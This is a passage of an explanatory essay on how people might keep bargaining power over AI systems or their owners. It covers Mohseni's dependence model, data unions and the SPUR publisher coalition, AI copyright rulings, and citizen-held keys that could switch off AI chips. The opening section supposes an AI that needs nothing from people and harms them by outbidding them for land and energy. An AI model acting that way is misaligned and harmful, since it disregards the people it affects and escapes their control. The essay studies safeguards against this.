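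Another objection is that a very rich economy could support people with a small share of its resources. If resources became 100 times as productive in people's hands, people would need a share of only 0.01, and an AI with an independence of 0.9 would depend on them enough to provide it. But if the AI needed nothing from people and they could not harm it, it would have no reason to give up even that share. Mohseni adds that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point.

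An AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone, but only if it has no use for what they own. Mohseni agrees that people left alone would be no worse off than before. Otherwise, the AI could harm them by outbidding them for land and energy, without starting a war. Growiec and colleagues likewise expect that separate human and AI economies could conflict over energy, land and minerals.

Law might also protect people. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that people could live off their property, as pensioners do, if AI systems obeyed the same laws as they do. In the model, a law that penalizes the AI for mistreating people counts as a penalty people can impose, so it works as long as the penalty stays large enough. Once people have lost their leverage, the law can bind an AI only if another AI enforces it or the AI has a built-in constraint, so people would be relying on the enforcer's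 care for them or on that constraint.

### When people control the AI

If AI remains a tool, the other party is the people who control it, and care means their care for everyone else. The condition stays the same, but some of the assumptions look less bleak. Prison is no less unpleasant for an owner whose machines have become ten times as productive, so the penalty others can impose need not shrink as output grows. Many owners would also have friends and relatives with no share in the AI, and some would be satisfied long before they owned everything. These are inferences, untested in the model, and the threat of prison works only while the owners do not control the police and courts.

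Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, give another reason for hope about a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that could do most human work. Rich countries already support many elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labor employers value little. Wealthy taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes those among them who cheat, and this could continue indefinitely. But Trammell and Ho understand why people might want a stronger guarantee than continued cooperation among the wealthy. Giving ordinary people something new to withhold would be one way to provide it.

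### Withholding information

AI companies need information that people produce, both to train their models and to answer questions about recent events. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and others bargain together over this information. They would pool their rights in a trusted organization, which would negotiate payment and permitted uses with AI companies.

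Sellers of information are in a weak position on their own. A news report may cost $5,000 to produce but almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price toward zero. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to make this worse, because it can extract value from anything public, including the parts that copyright doesn't protect.

Much of this information is also easy to replace. An AI company that cannot license one article about inflation can use another. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) warns that people who supply easily replaced data may face falling prices, and suggests that data unions set minimum standards for what their members offer.

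But even if every writer joined a union, AI companies could still train on synthetic data, which their own models generate. In interviews for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), AI practitioners said that people often used synthetic data to avoid dealing with data workers, although the work still required some human input. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) finds that synthetic data cannot fully replace varied real-world data for rare cases and new subjects. A model trained only on synthetic data can undergo "model collapse" and lose the unusual cases, but *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) cites research in which mixing in real data prevented this. AI companies therefore still need human data, but they have already copied huge amounts of it, which no union can take back.

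New information is a better candidate for a chokepoint, since no model can work out tonight's election results from last year's articles. But an AI company needs only one reliable source, so news organizations would have leverage only if most of them refused to supply their reporting. In February 2026 the Guardian, the BBC and three other British news organizations launched SPUR, a coalition that seeks common standards for AI licenses. More than 40 publishers, including the New York Times, joined in October (Tobitt (2026), *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). The same article reports that OpenAI had about 20 licensing deals with publishers and a similar number of lawsuits against it.

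By then SPUR had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). But the publishers' outside option is getting worse. Google was sending them 33 percent fewer visitors as AI answers reduced clicks, according to the same article. Publishers that lose income this way cannot hold out as long for a deal.

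In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to license content under a separate collective licensing scheme. Payments depend on use, so a company might pay more when its AI product displays detailed election results and credits the source than when it only checks a fact (Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Yahoo does not build the leading AI models, so its participation is weak evidence of whether the companies that do would pay.

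How much producers can withhold depends largely on the courts. If companies may train on published work without permission, producers control only what they keep private or can block. As of November 2026, US courts had not settled whether companies may do this (Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). In September, a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material from the publisher's legal database to build an AI search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be "fair use", which needs no permission. But the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*), and lawyers expected new cases to test the ruling's reach almost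 immediately.

A joint refusal might also break antitrust law, as the boycott by Washington's defense lawyers did. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to declare this kind of bargaining legal. They also call for better ways to estimate how much a set of data contributes to a model. Producers could use these estimates to judge an offer and perhaps to prove unlicensed use, though the proof would help little if a court decided that no license was necessary.

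### Withholding computing power

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that if a government only gives people money, it can later stop paying. They suggest that states also give each person a unique digital key to a portion of the country's AI computing power. Only that person could activate their portion or lease it to others. They compare this to workers' power to withhold labor. The proposal is only a few sentences long and leaves most of the details open. One possible design would use chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving valid codes from the people who hold their keys.

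Suppose citizens hold the keys to 30 percent of all AI computing, and output falls in proportion when they withhold it. In Mohseni's terms, they can impose a cost of 0.30, which is enough for people who need 0.25, even if the AI needs no human labor. The cost stays at 0.30 as AI becomes more productive, provided citizens also get keys to 30 percent of the new chips, whereas a fixed amount of damage would shrink relative to output.

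But more than 83 percent of them would have to act together. If only 60 percent join, the cost is 0.18, which is too low. AI representatives could be very useful for organizing them.

Computing power should also be harder to replace than labor. Growiec and colleagues expect hardware to become the main bottleneck once AI can do every essential task, so demand for it would grow as demand for workers disappeared. Citizens would all hold identical shares, but this would not necessarily drive down the price. In the example of the two towns, either town could meet the whole need, but if AI companies want every chip they can get, even citizens who compete with each other could charge a good rent. They would need to act together mainly for political aims, such as refusing computing power to a surveillance program.

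The other party could still get around the locks, for example by using chips abroad or old chips without locks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers computing as a means of controlling dangerous AI, warns that better algorithms may greatly reduce the amount of computing needed and that scattered computing is hard to track. If a company could do its most important work on the 70 percent of chips that citizens don't control, the cost citizens could impose would be well below 0.30.

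Another weakness is that someone who leases their portion for 20 years in return for a lump sum gives up the power to withhold it. Growiec and colleagues argue that similar schemes, which give everyone a share of the country's capital, would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate their holdings. Monthly leases would preserve more of the leverage, but people who lived on the rent could not refuse it for long without savings, much like workers without a strike fund.

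Ordinary shares would be simpler. Trammell and Ho rank redistribution plans by how much control they give people over capital. A basic income gives little. Shares give more, because owners can vote on company policy and still receive dividends if the company moves abroad. "Kill switches" give the most, because they would let people shut down or even destroy equipment they own. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that these may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if badly designed. But they compare switching off machines to a strike, and shares give owners no direct way to switch machines off.

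If the locks worked, citizens could enforce their rights without a court. But they would depend on whoever makes the chips and issues the keys. A government that issues keys might also keep copies or cancel them, and whoever guards a data center could try to remove the locks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to a related idea, using controls on chips to detect malicious uses of AI. It argues that such controls would put a security weakness into every advanced AI chip, might let the government spy on all AI computing, and could push AI use into an underground market. Citizens' keys would not be used for monitoring, but they would need similar hardware, and a thief who stole enough keys could switch off the AI that a hospital relied on.

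Citizens would also have to win this right early, because adding locks to chips already in use could be expensive or impossible, and the companies that paid for the chips would resist. Trammell and Ho urge people to consider such options before the set of politically feasible ones begins to shrink. A government that still needs its citizens' work and votes has a reason to grant the right, though this would let them switch off part of its economy. It could start by asking companies that want subsidies or public land for data centers to give citizens keys to some of the chips in return.
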